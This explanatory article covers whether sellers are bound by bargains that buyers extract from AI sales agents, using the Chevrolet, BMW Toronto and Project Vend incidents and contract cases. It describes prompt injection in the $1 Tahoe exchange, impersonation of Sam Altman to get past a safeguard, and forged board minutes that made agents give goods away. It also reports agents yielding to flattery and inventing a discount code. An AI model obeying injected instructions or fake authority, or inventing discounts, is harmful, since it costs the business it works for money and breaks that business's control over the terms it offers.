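# Pricing errors, unilateral mistake and bargains extracted from AI sellers

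## What happens when a buyer talks an AI seller into an absurd price?

An AI sales agent is software that quotes prices, negotiates with customers or takes orders for a business without a person approving each step. It runs on a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to write replies in ordinary language. Companies have used these agents on car dealers' websites, in online shops and to run office vending machines, and some buyers have got them to agree to prices that no human salesperson would accept. An extracted bargain is a deal in which the buyer talks the agent into terms the seller would have refused.

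Whether the seller must honour the price depends on contract law, most of which judges developed long before anyone could haggle with a program. Of the three best-known disputes, one ended with the chatbot being disabled, another with a refunded deposit, and the third with a dealer paying after a broadcaster called. No published account reports a lawsuit or a judgment.

### Three incidents

In mid-December 2023, visitors to the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a California car dealer, found that its chatbot would do more than answer questions about cars. The chatbot, supplied by the software company Fullpath, used OpenAI's ChatGPT. One visitor had it write code for a fluid dynamics problem. Another, Chris Bakke, told it to end each reply by saying that the reply was a legally binding offer, however ridiculous the question. He then offered $1 for a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe, and the chatbot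 accepted. VentureBeat reported that the car's list price started at $58,195.

Bakke did not get a Tahoe. The transaction never went through and nobody enforced it, according to Williams, in *Keep Your Firm Far Away From Whatever AI Chevy Was Using*. The dealer dropped the chatbot, and General Motors put out a mild statement about "the importance of human intelligence and analysis with AI-generated content". Horwitz, the chief executive of Fullpath, the chatbot's vendor, was more combative. In *What Really Happened When Fullpath’s ChatGPT Chatbot Went Viral* (2023), he gave the company's own count of 3,000 attempts to make the chatbot say silly things and said 99% of them failed, which would still leave about thirty that worked. In a statement for The Autopian's *There Were More Than 3,000+ Attempts To Hack Dealership’s AI Chatbot*, Fullpath also claimed to have thwarted every attempt to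 "hack" the chat, but it meant that no dealership data had leaked, which has no bearing on prices.

Simply asking for a $1 car does not seem to have been enough to get a chatbot to agree. Reporters for Motor1's *We Tried To Buy A $1 Ford Bronco From AI Chatbots* asked a Michigan Ford dealer's chatbot, also from Fullpath, and it refused. Fullpath had released an update to detect and ban pranksters, which may partly explain the refusal.

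The British case rests on a single anonymous post. On 6 February 2026 the owner of a small business asked for help on a Reddit legal advice forum, and Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* and dev.ua's *A shopper in Britain convinced an AI assistant* both retell his account. His chatbot answered questions between six in the evening and nine in the morning. It could also register orders, but he had never meant it to make financial decisions. It had run for six months without trouble when a customer spent an hour chatting with it, moving from arithmetic to percentages to discounts on an imaginary order, and praising its answers. The chatbot produced a 25% discount code and later raised the discount to 80%.

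The shop's checkout did not recognise the code, so the customer typed it into the comments box, placed the order and paid a deposit. The owner cancelled the order, the customer threatened to sue, and the owner refunded the deposit. The owner said the order was worth more than £8,000, but it is unclear whether that was before or after the discount. The customer expected either to pay about £1,600 for £8,000 worth of goods or to pay £8,000 for about £40,000 worth. Neither retelling includes the chat log or the customer's version.

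In the third incident, which became public in June 2026, the dealer was the buyer. Zack Giacomelli, facing a large repair bill on his 2021 BMW X3, asked BMW Toronto whether it would take the car back. The dealership's chatbot, Quinn, answered by text, asked about the car and offered 27,162.79 Canadian dollars, exactly what he still owed on it. He countered with $28,000. Quinn replied that this "sounds reasonable" and proposed that he come in that afternoon to settle it, according to The Autopian's *BMW Dealership Honors Terrible Deal Made By Its AI Chatbot*, which draws on reporting by the Canadian broadcaster CBC News. A salesperson then phoned to tell him that Quinn was a chatbot, that the offer was an error and that the dealership would pay $20,000 at most.

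Giacomelli only haggled, without lying or planting instructions for the chatbot. He did not know he was texting with software because the chatbot never identified itself as such, according to Carscoops' *He Thought He Beat A BMW Salesman On Price*. The error came from the dealer's side. According to Edelstein's *BMW Dealer Forced to Pay $5,000 Extra for Used X3* (2026), the sales manager explained that, after an employee's miscommunication, the chatbot mistook the amount Giacomelli owed for the amount the dealership was willing to pay. The dealership reinstated the $27,162.79 offer after CBC News contacted it, and Giacomelli accepted. BMW Toronto now leaves buyback offers to its human staff and tells customers when they are dealing with AI.

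The nearest thing to a precedent is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for its chatbot's wrong information about bereavement fares. However, the customer had not talked the chatbot into giving that information.

### How an AI sales agent works

The business or its vendor first writes instructions for the AI in plain language, called the system prompt. For example, the AI company Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put Claude in charge of a small shop in its San Francisco office and published part of the instructions in *Project Vend*. Anthropic told Claude that it owned a vending machine, that its task was to make a profit, and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

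When a customer writes in, the software combines the instructions, any product data, the conversation so far and the new message into one text and passes it to the model. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and engineers call this limit the context window. The model then writes a reply piece by piece, usually with some randomness in the choice of words, so the same question can get a different answer on another day. This makes the software non-deterministic, unlike an ordinary web checkout, which always gives the same output for the same input.

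Many agents also have tools, which are links to other software that let certain model outputs change a price, create a discount code, send a payment link or place an order. These tools greatly affect what a buyer can get. Anthropic's shopkeeper could change prices on the self-checkout, so a customer who persuaded it paid less immediately. The British chatbot only produced text that looked like a discount code, and the checkout rejected it.

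A seller can put a price limit in the model's instructions or in ordinary code outside the model. The model will follow an instruction such as "never sell below cost" most of the time. But it also reads the buyer's messages as text in the same context window, and nothing in the design guarantees that one sentence from the seller will outweigh a hundred from the buyer. A limit in code, such as a checkout that ignores unknown discount codes, applies regardless of what the buyer tells the model.

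Training adds to the problem because developers train these models to be helpful assistants. Anthropic suspected that this had made its shopkeeper far too quick to grant requests for discounts. A chatbot also keeps answering for as long as somebody types, whereas a shop assistant would have walked away from the British customer well before the hour was up.

### Project Vend

Anthropic's shop is the best-documented case of customers wearing down an AI seller. Anthropic ran the first phase for about a month in the spring of 2025 with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems for safety. The shop was a small fridge with some baskets on top and an iPad for checkout. Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices, dealt with suppliers and answered customers on Slack. Andon Labs employees did the physical work and also acted as the wholesaler, which the model had not been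 told. The customers were Anthropic's own staff, who immediately tried to make it misbehave.

Claudius gave numerous discount codes to customers who pleaded for them, let others reduce prices it had already quoted, and gave some items away, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. It offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who made up 99% of its customers by one customer's estimate. When that customer questioned the discount, Claudius announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but it was issuing them again within days. Its largest loss came from a craze for metal cubes, which it priced without research and sold below cost.

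Softness towards customers does not explain all of this. Claudius also failed to notice a chance to profit when it was offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online. It did refuse orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances. So the model refused requests that posed the kind of danger AI developers usually guard against, but gave way when the only harm was to the shop's margin.

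The follow-up, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025), covers a second phase with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. Claudius now had software to track customers, an inventory list that always showed what each item had cost, a proper web browser, and a way to collect payment before ordering anything. Its boss, a second AI agent called "Seymour Cash", set targets and had to approve financial decisions.

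The shop's results improved, and weeks with a negative margin largely disappeared. After Cash arrived as chief executive, discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. But Cash approved about eight times as many of the requests for leniency that Claudius passed up to it as it refused, and it refused more than a hundred. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both cost the shop all the revenue from a sale, while a discount costs only part of it. Anthropic thought the business may have made money in spite of Cash, because Cash and Claudius were the same underlying model and had the same blind spots.

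Requiring Claudius to follow a set procedure helped more. Anthropic's staff made it check prices and delivery times with its research tools before answering a request for a new product, and its quotes became higher and more realistic. Firmer instructions also reduced unwise discounts. It is hard to tell how much each change contributed, because Anthropic kept adjusting several things at once and customers had begun to tire of asking for deals and moved on to other tricks. Some tried to buy gold bars below the market price. One proposed that the shop agree in advance on a price for a large quantity of onions in January, and Cash offered terms for 400 pounds at 65 cents before a colleague pointed out that a US statute of 1958 bans onion futures.

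The harshest test took place outside the company, in the newsroom of the *Wall Street Journal*, which let Anthropic install a machine there in November 2025. Joanna Stern's account of the test also ran in To Vima. The older version of Claudius kept to its rules with a handful of colleagues in the chat, but not with nearly seventy. One reporter spent more than 140 messages getting it to declare a free-for-all. Another cited a nonexistent company rule and demanded that it stop charging, and every price went to zero. The operation was soon more than $1,000 in the red. The second version, which had Cash in place, at first rejected requests for lower prices. Then the first reporter produced forged company papers and minutes of a board meeting that never happened. Both agents accepted the documents and made everything free again.

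These experiments are good evidence of how an agent gives way, but poor evidence of how often shoppers will make it do so. The customers were insiders having fun, and the models date from 2025. Anthropic had added no special defences against manipulation, and its red-team head told Stern that the model in the newsroom had fewer guardrails than the ones ordinary Claude users get. Andon Labs has since moved on to larger ventures, in which a lead agent oversees others that handle purchasing, customers and logistics (Fortune, 2026). PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that a customer at Andon's San Francisco shop offered to make a video about the place in return for a discount, and the lead agent settled on a free sweatshirt, as a human manager might well have done.

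### Offer, acceptance and the objective test

In common-law countries such as England, Canada and the United States, a contract needs an offer and an acceptance. An offer states terms and shows that the person making it will be bound as soon as the other side agrees. Acceptance is agreement to those exact terms. A reply with different terms is a counteroffer, which rejects the original offer and replaces it. The person who made an offer can normally withdraw it until the other side accepts it.

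Each side must also give something in exchange, which lawyers call consideration. Courts usually do not ask whether it was enough. A dollar can buy a car if both parties mean it to, so an absurd price does not by itself defeat a contract. The price is still evidence of what the parties meant, or of what each could believe about the other.

Under the objective test of agreement, courts decide what somebody meant by asking what a reasonable person in the other party's position would have understood from the words and conduct. Suppose a man writes "I'll take £500 for the piano" when he means £5,000. He has offered it for £500, and a buyer who reasonably takes him at his word is entitled to hold him to it. The test protects people who rely on what others tell them, so it does not protect a buyer who knows that the seller does not mean what he says.

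A court can apply the objective test to a language model even if the model has no intentions, because the court only needs to know how the exchange looked from the customer's side.

The Toronto exchange looked like a deal, but it is hard to say at what price. Under the ordinary rule, Giacomelli rejected the offer of $27,162.79 and made his own when he asked for $28,000. If the reply "sounds reasonable" and the appointment amounted to acceptance, he had a contract at $28,000, which is more than he eventually got. If they only continued the negotiation, he had no contract and the dealership was free to withdraw. Edelstein reports that a lawyer whom CBC News consulted thought it reasonable to believe that an agreement was in place, since the chatbot had arranged a meeting to lock it in.

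The Chevrolet exchange looks much weaker, even though it contained the wording of a contract. A reasonable person would not think a car dealer was willing to sell a new Tahoe for $1. The chatbot's statement that the offer was legally binding adds nothing, because Bakke had told it to say so and therefore learned nothing from it about what the dealer wanted.

### Five ways to arrive at a wrong price

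How a price came about strongly affects what a buyer could reasonably believe, and the incidents include several kinds of event that the law may treat differently.

A technical glitch is a fault in data or code that produces a price nobody chose. The buyer has done nothing to cause it and may not notice it. Web shops had glitches such as misplaced decimal points long before language models. If the sales manager is right that a loan balance ended up where a valuation should have been, Quinn's opening figure was also the result of a technical glitch.

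Language models have added another kind of error, the hallucination, which is a fluent, confident claim that is false. For a time Claudius told customers to send their payments to an account that did not exist, and the agent at Andon Labs' shop told a reporter that it sold tea, which it does not. Again, the customer has not caused the error. A hallucination is harder to spot than a glitch because it is a sentence that makes sense, sometimes with a reason attached.

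In hard bargaining, the buyer may press, flatter, threaten to go elsewhere and ask repeatedly, but says nothing false about the facts. Giacomelli did it in one text message. Much of what Anthropic's staff did to get discounts went no further than this. Some sellers invite it. Fortune (2024) reported on Nibble, a chatbot that shops install so that customers can haggle with it. Its makers recommend it for clearing stock and for expensive goods. One man who had used it to get money off a mattress was surprised at how easy it was and expected people to start sharing guides to getting the best price, though a customer who followed such a guide would still be bargaining.

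Lying to the agent is a different matter, and the law has long dealt with deception. The *Wall Street Journal*'s forged board minutes are the clearest example. In the Chevrolet case, The Decoder reported that one user got around a safeguard the dealer had added by posing as Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. In such cases the agent gives in because it has accepted a false claim, as a human clerk might, though a clerk probably wouldn't have believed the Altman story.

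Prompt injection has no close human counterpart. The buyer writes text to get the model to follow it as an instruction, when the model should treat it only as content from a customer. The text need not contain a lie, and it is hardly bargaining, because it doesn't try to convince anyone that the price is fair. Bakke did this to the Chevrolet chatbot when he set a rule for its replies, as if he were the operator, before he mentioned a price.

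Real conversations can fit more than one of these descriptions. The British customer flattered the chatbot, which is a kind of bargaining, but he also got it to do calculations for a hypothetical order and then relied on the answer to place a real one. The model made up the code he used. A court would want to see the whole chat log before deciding whether he had driven a hard bargain or set a trap, and would probably ask what he thought when the checkout refused the code.

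## Is a price quoted by a chatbot an offer that can be accepted?

Most displayed prices are what English lawyers call invitations to treat, meaning they invite customers to make offers, which the shop can then accept or refuse. A customer who answers "I'll take it" to a chatbot's quoted price completes the contract if the quote is an offer. If it is only an invitation to treat, the customer has made an offer, and the seller may still refuse it.

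### Shelves, advertisements and websites

The leading case on shop displays is *Pharmaceutical Society of Great Britain v Boots Cash Chemists (Southern) Ltd* (1953). Boots, a British chain of chemists, had opened a self-service shop where customers put medicines in a basket and paid at a desk, with a pharmacist standing by. A 1933 statute allowed listed poisons to be sold only under a pharmacist's supervision. The Pharmaceutical Society argued that the sale took place when the customer put the bottle in the basket, before the pharmacist could object. The England and Wales Court of Appeal held that the customer makes the offer at the desk and the shop accepts it there. Otherwise, a customer who picked up one bottle would have to pay for it even after seeing a better one further along the shelf.

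The same rule covers most advertisements. LawTeacher's *Partridge v Crittenden* summarises a case in which a man advertised bramblefinches at 25 shillings each and magistrates convicted him of offering wild birds for sale. The High Court quashed the conviction in 1968 because he had only invited offers. A seller with limited stock does not mean to promise a bird to every reader who sends money. Lord Parker saw business sense in treating advertisements this way, except perhaps where the advertiser was a manufacturer.

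An advertisement can still be an offer if it leaves nothing to negotiate. In April 1956 a Minneapolis shop advertised three fur coats "worth to $100" for $1 each, first come, first served. A week later it advertised a stole worth $139.50, also for $1, as Quimbee's *Lefkowitz v. Great Minneapolis Surplus Store* recounts. Morris Lefkowitz was first in the shop both times, but the staff refused to sell to him, citing a "house rule" that the bargains were for women. The Supreme Court of Minnesota, in *Lefkowitz v. Great Minneapolis Surplus Store, Inc* (1957), upheld an award of $138.50, the value of the stole less his dollar. According to the *Michigan Law Review*'s case note *Contracts*, the court found the stole advertisement clear, definite and explicit. It rejected the claim for a coat because "worth to $100" gave no reliable value. The shop could not rely on the house rule because it had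 invoked it only after Lefkowitz accepted.

Article 11 of the United Nations (2005) Convention on the Use of Electronic Communications in International Contracts, in force since 2013, sets a rule for websites. A proposal that is open to anyone using an information system, and not addressed to specific parties, is an invitation to make offers unless it clearly shows that its maker intends to be bound. This applies even if the website has an interactive application for placing orders.

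The drafters had considered the opposite rule. Some scholars argued that a site where customers can order and pay on the spot makes an offer "open for acceptance while stocks last", because customers will reasonably think that their order forms a contract. The explanatory note (United Nations, 2007) gives two reasons against this. A seller with limited stock could face orders from an unlimited number of buyers, and many sellers already stated on their websites that their prices did not bind them. According to the note, some businesses, such as online auctions, may work differently.

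Article 11 would not have applied to the $1 Chevrolet or the BMW in Toronto, because the Convention covers only contracts between parties with places of business in different countries and excludes purchases for personal, family or household use. It could apply to an AI sales agent that sells machine parts to a foreign factory. Even there, the wording leaves a large gap, because a price that the agent works out for one customer after ten minutes of haggling is addressed to that customer, even though the chat window is open to everyone.

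### Machines that conclude contracts

In 1964 Francis Thornton drove up to an automatic car park in London. A light turned green, a machine pushed out a ticket, and he parked. When he came back for the car, he was badly hurt in an accident that was partly the fault of the company that ran the car park. The company relied on a condition excluding liability for injury. It was posted on a pillar inside, and small print on the ticket referred to it.

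In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking Ltd* (1970), the England and Wales Court of Appeal found for Thornton because the company had not done enough to bring the condition it relied on to his notice. Lord Denning also explained how a person contracts with a machine. The owner makes the offer by holding the machine out as ready to take money, and the customer accepts by putting money in. Words on the ticket come too late to change the terms. The other two judges left open exactly when the contract arose, so only Lord Denning gave this reasoning, but later courts took it up.

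One of them was the English High Court in *Software Solutions Partners* (2007), a tax case about a company whose software let insurance brokers deal with insurers electronically. According to Taxation's *R (on the application of Software Solutions Partners Ltd) v CRC* (2007), the customs authority considered the software able to assess and accept risks for the insurers, and ruled that the company's services were not exempt from VAT. The Singapore Court of Appeal described the process in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020, on eLitigation). A broker typed in the customer's details, and the software calculated quotes and checked the risk against each insurer's criteria. Once the customer agreed, the software generated the policy. The High Court compared this to the car park and held that the policy bound the insurer even while nobody at the insurer knew of it.

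So a seller cannot escape a contract merely because no human saw it being made. Clifford Chance's *Legal considerations around smart contracts* (2021) likewise accepts that a program's owner may learn only afterwards that he has made a contract. The insurers had not seen the individual policies, but they had chosen in advance the criteria for the risks they would take. The owner of the British shop had made no such decision about an 80% discount. *Software Solutions Partners* is therefore good authority that a machine can conclude a contract unsupervised, but weaker authority that the seller has agreed to whatever terms the machine produces.

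### An agent that haggles

The reasons for treating a shelf price as an invitation mostly do not apply when an AI agent negotiates with one person. Only one customer has the quote, so the seller does not risk many acceptances at once. That customer has also gone beyond browsing by naming the goods and arguing about the price. A message that names the goods, the quantity and the price, and asks whether the customer wants to go ahead, has all the features of an offer.

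Much still depends on what the seller has led customers to expect of the agent. Helms, Krieser and Wolf (2024), in *Can Chatbot Interactions Lead To Enforceable Contracts?*, ask whether the Chevrolet chatbot could have sold the Tahoe at its sticker price, and answer "maybe". They think the chatbot could well have bound the dealer if the dealer had presented it as a way to buy a car. A retailer's parcel-tracking chatbot is much less likely to make a binding offer of free shipping. *Smart legal contracts under English law*, by Norton Rose Fulbright, reports the Law Commission's view that in England, too, whether the parties held out their programs as a means of reaching agreement is a question of fact.

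A discount code that works at the checkout strengthens the buyer's case because it shows that the seller's ordering system, and not just the chatbot, will sell at the reduced price. A code for 10% off everything, sent to a whole mailing list, is probably like a lower price on a shelf, and the customer still makes the offer at the checkout. A code that an agent issues to one buyer for a particular order, after bargaining, looks more like an offer that the buyer accepts by ordering.

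The checkout had rejected the British customer's discount code, so on the most natural reading he was asking the shop to sell on terms it had not offered, and the owner was free to refuse. To win, the customer would have to show that the chat itself contained a binding promise of 80% off.

### Jokes and absurd prices

Some statements have the form of an offer, but no sensible person would take them for one. A Pepsi commercial in the 1990s showed goods that customers could get with points from Pepsi drinks, ending with a Harrier fighter jet for 7 million points. The Seattle Times' *Judge* (1999) reported that Pepsi also sold points for 10 cents each, which put the price of a jet at $700,000. John Leonard tried to claim one and then sued.

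Leonard lost in the federal district court in Manhattan (*Leonard v. Pepsico, Inc.*, 1999). The appeal court's short ruling, on FindLaw, lists three grounds: the commercial was not an offer, no objective person could have concluded that it really offered a jet, and the alleged contract did not meet New York's requirement of a written document. The first ground is the ordinary rule on advertisements. The second would defeat the claim even if Pepsi had written to Leonard personally, so it matters more for chatbots, which address customers individually.

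*Lucy v. Zehmer*, decided in Virginia in 1954, shows the limits of the joke defence. Over drinks in a restaurant, Zehmer wrote on the back of a bill that he and his wife would sell Lucy their farm for $50,000, and both of them signed. He later said he had been joking. The court made him sell because Lucy had good reason to take him seriously. The two men had discussed the terms, Zehmer had rewritten the note so that his wife could sign too, and the price was believable. Open Casebook's *Contract Formation* treats the case as an early example of the objective approach that American courts still follow. By the same reasoning, a price limit hidden in a chatbot's instructions should not matter if the customer has no reason to suspect it.

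The $1 Tahoe is like Leonard, where the court found no offer. A very low price doesn't settle the question by itself, since Lefkowitz got his stole for a dollar. Shops sell a few things at a loss to draw a crowd, and readers could tell from "first come, first served" that this was such a promotion. Nothing in the Chevrolet chat suggested a promotion, and Helms and colleagues see almost no chance that a court would enforce an agreement obtained by telling a chatbot to agree. The writing requirement that counted against Leonard would not have applied to Bakke, since the American rule for goods starts at a price of $500.

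Most extracted bargains will be harder to dismiss as too good to be believed. Shops do hold clearance sales at 80% off, and $28,000 is an ordinary price for a used BMW. A seller who wants to avoid being bound by a price like that needs a different argument.

### Order confirmations and dispatch clauses

Online shops commonly try to specify in their terms of sale when a contract forms. A typical dispatch clause says that the customer's order is an offer, that the automatic email only acknowledges it, and that the shop accepts when it sends the goods. Until then, the shop can cancel and refund the order without breaking a contract. This gives a person or more reliable software time to notice an unusual price.

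Without such a clause, the wording of the automatic email can decide the case. An email that says "We have received your order" does not accept the order, but one that says "Your order is confirmed and will arrive on Friday" reads like an acceptance, even though no employee wrote or saw it. In *Chwee Kin Keong and Others v Digilandmall.com Pte Ltd* (2004), a dispute over mispriced printers, the Singapore High Court warned web merchants to make sure their automated responses correctly reflect their intentions.

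A dispatch clause has to reach the customer before the sale is concluded. If the agent concludes the sale in the chat and the clause first appears in a later email, it comes too late, as the small print on Thornton's ticket did. Even a clause the customer saw beforehand may conflict with the agent's message that "it's a deal", and courts usually prefer negotiated words to standard terms that contradict them.

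A seller could deny that its machine makes contracts. In a post on JD Supra, the law firm Allen & Overy repeats a question from the barrister Nik Yeo about an imaginary vending machine with a notice saying that its operator does not intend to enter into legal relations with any user. The firm thought most people would probably use the machine anyway. For a shop that wants customers to rely on its prices, such a notice seems a drastic way to avoid the occasional bad bargain.

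### One sale, message by message

Suppose a furniture shop's website lists a desk at £600. The listing is an invitation to treat. A buyer asks in the chat whether the shop would accept a lower price per desk if he bought four. This is an enquiry, because he has not committed to buying anything.

Suppose a shop's AI sales agent tells a customer that it can do four of an item for £2,100. This may well be an offer, since the message is addressed to the customer and fixes the goods, the number and the price. If the customer says yes, there may be a contract immediately. The shop would argue that the agent only gives information and that customers buy at the checkout. That argument is much stronger if the chat button reads "Questions?" than if it reads "Make us an offer".

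Instead he says that he will pay £2,050. That is a counteroffer, and he can no longer insist on £2,100 if the shop loses interest. The agent replies that they have a deal and gives him a code to enter at the checkout. This reply seems to be an offer to sell at £2,050 if he places the order, although taken literally it is an acceptance that creates a contract. If he closed the window at this point, most people would be astonished to learn that the shop could sue him for the £2,050.

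He enters the code, the checkout shows £2,050, and he pays. If the agent's last message was an offer, he has accepted it by paying, much as a driver accepts by putting money into a machine. If the shop's website works like the shelves at Boots, he has only made an offer, which the shop has yet to accept or reject.

Seconds later an automatic email arrives. If it confirms the order and gives a delivery date, it probably counts as acceptance of his offer, unless he had notice of a dispatch clause before he paid. If he did have notice, and nothing in the chat or at the checkout had already concluded the sale, the contract arises only when the desks leave the warehouse. Until then the shop can refund his £2,050 and keep the desks.

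## Is the company bound by what its AI agent says?

A message in a chat window can be a seller's offer only if it counts as the seller's own message. Attribution is the rule that decides whose message an automated system's output is. One theory treats an AI sales agent as a tool, so whatever it writes is the seller's own act. Another treats it like an employee, whose promises bind the employer only within limits. The two theories nearly always give the same result for an ordinary customer, but they may give different results for a buyer who had to coax the agent into agreeing to his price.

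### The AI as a tool

American judges dealt with an early version of this problem more than fifty years ago. Alfred Bockhorst of Kansas stopped paying for his car insurance, and the policy lapsed in August 1969. At 12:45 a.m. on 4 October he had an accident that killed a pedestrian. Later that morning he posted a cheque for six months' premium to the local agent of his insurer, State Farm, and then went to tell the agent about the accident. The agent forwarded the cheque to the regional office without mentioning the accident or what time he had received the payment. Without that information, the office's computer automatically reinstated the policy from 12:01 a.m. that day, 44 minutes before the accident.

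In *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company v. Bockhorst* (1972), State Farm argued that a computer had unavoidably produced the reinstatement and that the company had never chosen to cover the accident. The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held the company to the policy. It reasoned that "if the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault", because a computer works only with the information and directions that people give it.

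The court also relied on what State Farm's employees knew. Its claims staff knew about the accident by 6 October, four days before the company posted the reinstatement notice, but the company waited until 18 November to tell Bockhorst that he had no cover. Bockhorst had concealed nothing. The Tenth Circuit therefore held that State Farm had knowingly given up its right to refuse him. The case is good authority that a company cannot blame its computer, but it is less helpful to a buyer who gets a price from a chatbot at night, when no employee who could object knows about it.

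Legislators later adopted the same view of computers. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA, 1999) is the model for most US state law on electronic contracts, including contracts for the sale of goods. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to messages without an individual reviewing each step. According to the official comments, an electronic agent is a tool despite its name, and whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results because the tool has no will of its own.

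Under section 9 of UETA, an electronic record is attributable to a person if it was that person's act. According to the comments, this includes the acts of the person's electronic agent, such as a computer that sends a purchase order when it receives certain stock figures. A party may prove attribution in any manner. The effect of the record is a separate question, which depends on the context and surrounding circumstances. So a message attributable to the seller can still be a joke, an invitation to treat or a mistake.

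Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what they were doing or what terms they reached. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a human customer. According to the comments, the necessary intention comes from the programming and use of the machine. Ordinary contract law still determines the terms, and the drafters wanted to change the law of mistake as little as possible.

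The drafters had in mind software that stays within preset instructions, but they also foresaw programs that might learn from experience and devise new instructions, and left courts free to interpret the definition accordingly. A language model easily fits the definition of an electronic agent, but the comment about intention suits it less well. A manufacturer that programs a computer to reorder bolts when stocks fall below 500 has chosen that purchase in advance, whereas a shop that tells a model to be helpful and make a profit has not chosen any particular price. By letting the model deal with customers, the shop has probably made the model's messages its own, but a court can learn little from that choice about the terms the shop was willing to accept.

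The federal E-SIGN Act, most of which took effect in October 2000, is less specific. Under section 7001(h) of the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* (2011), a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because electronic agents helped to make it, provided that their action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The subsection does not explain when an action is attributable, so a court has to look elsewhere, usually to state law. A state that adopts UETA in its standard form may also replace section 7001 with UETA for the purposes of state law.

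### The Model Law

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. It is a template for national statutes and has no force in a country until enacted there. UNCITRAL (2025) published the text with a guide that describes automated systems as tools with no independent will or legal personality. Unlike UETA, the Model Law expressly covers non-deterministic systems.

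Article 5 has much the same effect as section 14 of UETA. A court may not deny that a contract is valid or enforceable solely because no human reviewed the steps that led to it. The same rule applies to a single step, such as an offer.

Article 7 deals with attribution. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions, perhaps by signing up to the rules of a trading platform, that procedure applies. Otherwise a fallback rule attributes the action to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". The guide explains that this should be the person with the strongest link to the action, judged objectively. A court may consider:

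- who deployed the system
- who controlled its settings and the action
- who benefited from the action
- the nature and purpose of the contract
- trade usage and the parties' past practice

The person need not have known what the system was doing at the time.

The fallback rule is useful when several companies helped provide one chatbot. In Watsonville, Fullpath supplied the software and OpenAI's model wrote the replies, but the dealer put the chatbot on its own website to help sell its cars. Under the Model Law, the replies would almost certainly count as the dealer's. The dealer could still pursue any claim it had against Fullpath, because the Model Law does not cover relations between a business and its supplier.

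A surprising outcome is not enough to defeat attribution under the third paragraph of article 7. If this rule applied to the British shop, the owner could not disown the 80% discount merely because it surprised him. The guide leaves such complaints to other rules, such as the law of mistake and the optional article 8 on unexpected actions.

Attribution can still fail if an outsider takes over the system. A price that a hacker sends from the seller's account is not the seller's act, and the comments on UETA mention security procedures as one way to settle whether a hacker was involved. A seller might argue that prompt injection is similar, since Bakke dictated how the Chevrolet chatbot should end its replies and so arguably used it himself to produce an acceptance. But Bakke typed into a chat box that the dealer had opened to the public, whereas a hacker breaks into a system.

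### Amazon v. Perplexity

In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered whose act it is when an AI agent shops for a user, although the dispute was not about a contract. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet. Its optional assistant can look for goods on Amazon and work inside the user's password-protected account. Amazon told Perplexity that it did not allow this, and in November 2025 sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian statute. A district judge granted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity in March 2026, but the Ninth Circuit set it aside on 4 August.

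The federal statute punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation, so the court had to decide who had accessed Amazon's computers. Comet's assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions for navigating the site. Only the browser on the user's machine communicates with Amazon. The judges called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". They concluded that the user had accessed Amazon's computers with the assistant's help, and that Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity had accessed them.

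The Ninth Circuit limited its holding to the meaning of "access" in the two statutes, on the evidence before it, and expressly declined to create a new legal regime for AI agents. The ruling is much narrower than the headline of PYMNTS's *Ninth Circuit Rules AI Agents Act on Behalf of Users, Not Developers* (2026) suggests. The court did not decide whether Perplexity might be liable for the assistant's actions in other contexts, including tort (the law of civil wrongs), or whether a developer could control an assistant so closely that the developer itself gained access. Because Amazon had only asked for a preliminary injunction, the judges were assessing its chances of success, not giving a final judgment.

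Some of the court's reasoning would not apply in contract law. The federal statute is mainly criminal, so the court resolved doubts about its meaning against liability. It also worried that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary shoppers criminals. A judge deciding who bears the cost of a bad bargain has no such reason to favour one side.

A buyer could still cite the case by analogy. If the person who sets an AI agent to work is the one who acts, then the party acting through a car dealer's chatbot is the dealer, not the chatbot's developer. But the Ninth Circuit did not consider what a person agrees to by acting through an AI agent. It noted that Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service for users.

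### The AI as an employee

In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act on behalf of another, the principal, and under the principal's control. An agent can change the principal's legal position, for example by making a contract. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, the American Law Institute's summary of this area of law, distinguishes actual authority from apparent authority. An agent has actual authority to do what it reasonably believes the principal wants, given what the principal has communicated. Apparent authority, which protects outsiders, arises when a third party reasonably believes that someone has authority to act for the principal and that belief is "traceable to the principal's manifestations", meaning the principal's own words or conduct (*Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*). If a dealership gives a man a desk, a badge and the title of sales manager, it cannot get out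 of a sale below $20,000 by revealing that it had privately told him not to go that low.

Software is not an agent in this sense. It is not a legal person, so it cannot agree to act for anyone or owe anyone a duty of loyalty. When a human agent exceeds their authority and the principal escapes the contract, the customer can usually sue the agent, but a customer cannot sue a chatbot, which also has no money to pay damages. UETA's phrase "electronic agent" does not change this. The Model Law preserves the law of agency only for the people who use automated systems, who may themselves be acting for someone else.

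A court could still borrow the rules by analogy, as Hinojosa recommends. She argues that customers have good reason to trust a chatbot with the company's branding and an official customer-service role, and that they cannot tell which of its promises the company has authorised. In her view, the company should pay for the chatbot's mistakes because it chose the chatbot, sets its procedures and can monitor it. Critics may object that this would discourage firms from trying new technology. She answers that the law has no reason to subsidise innovation that works only by shifting costs to consumers.

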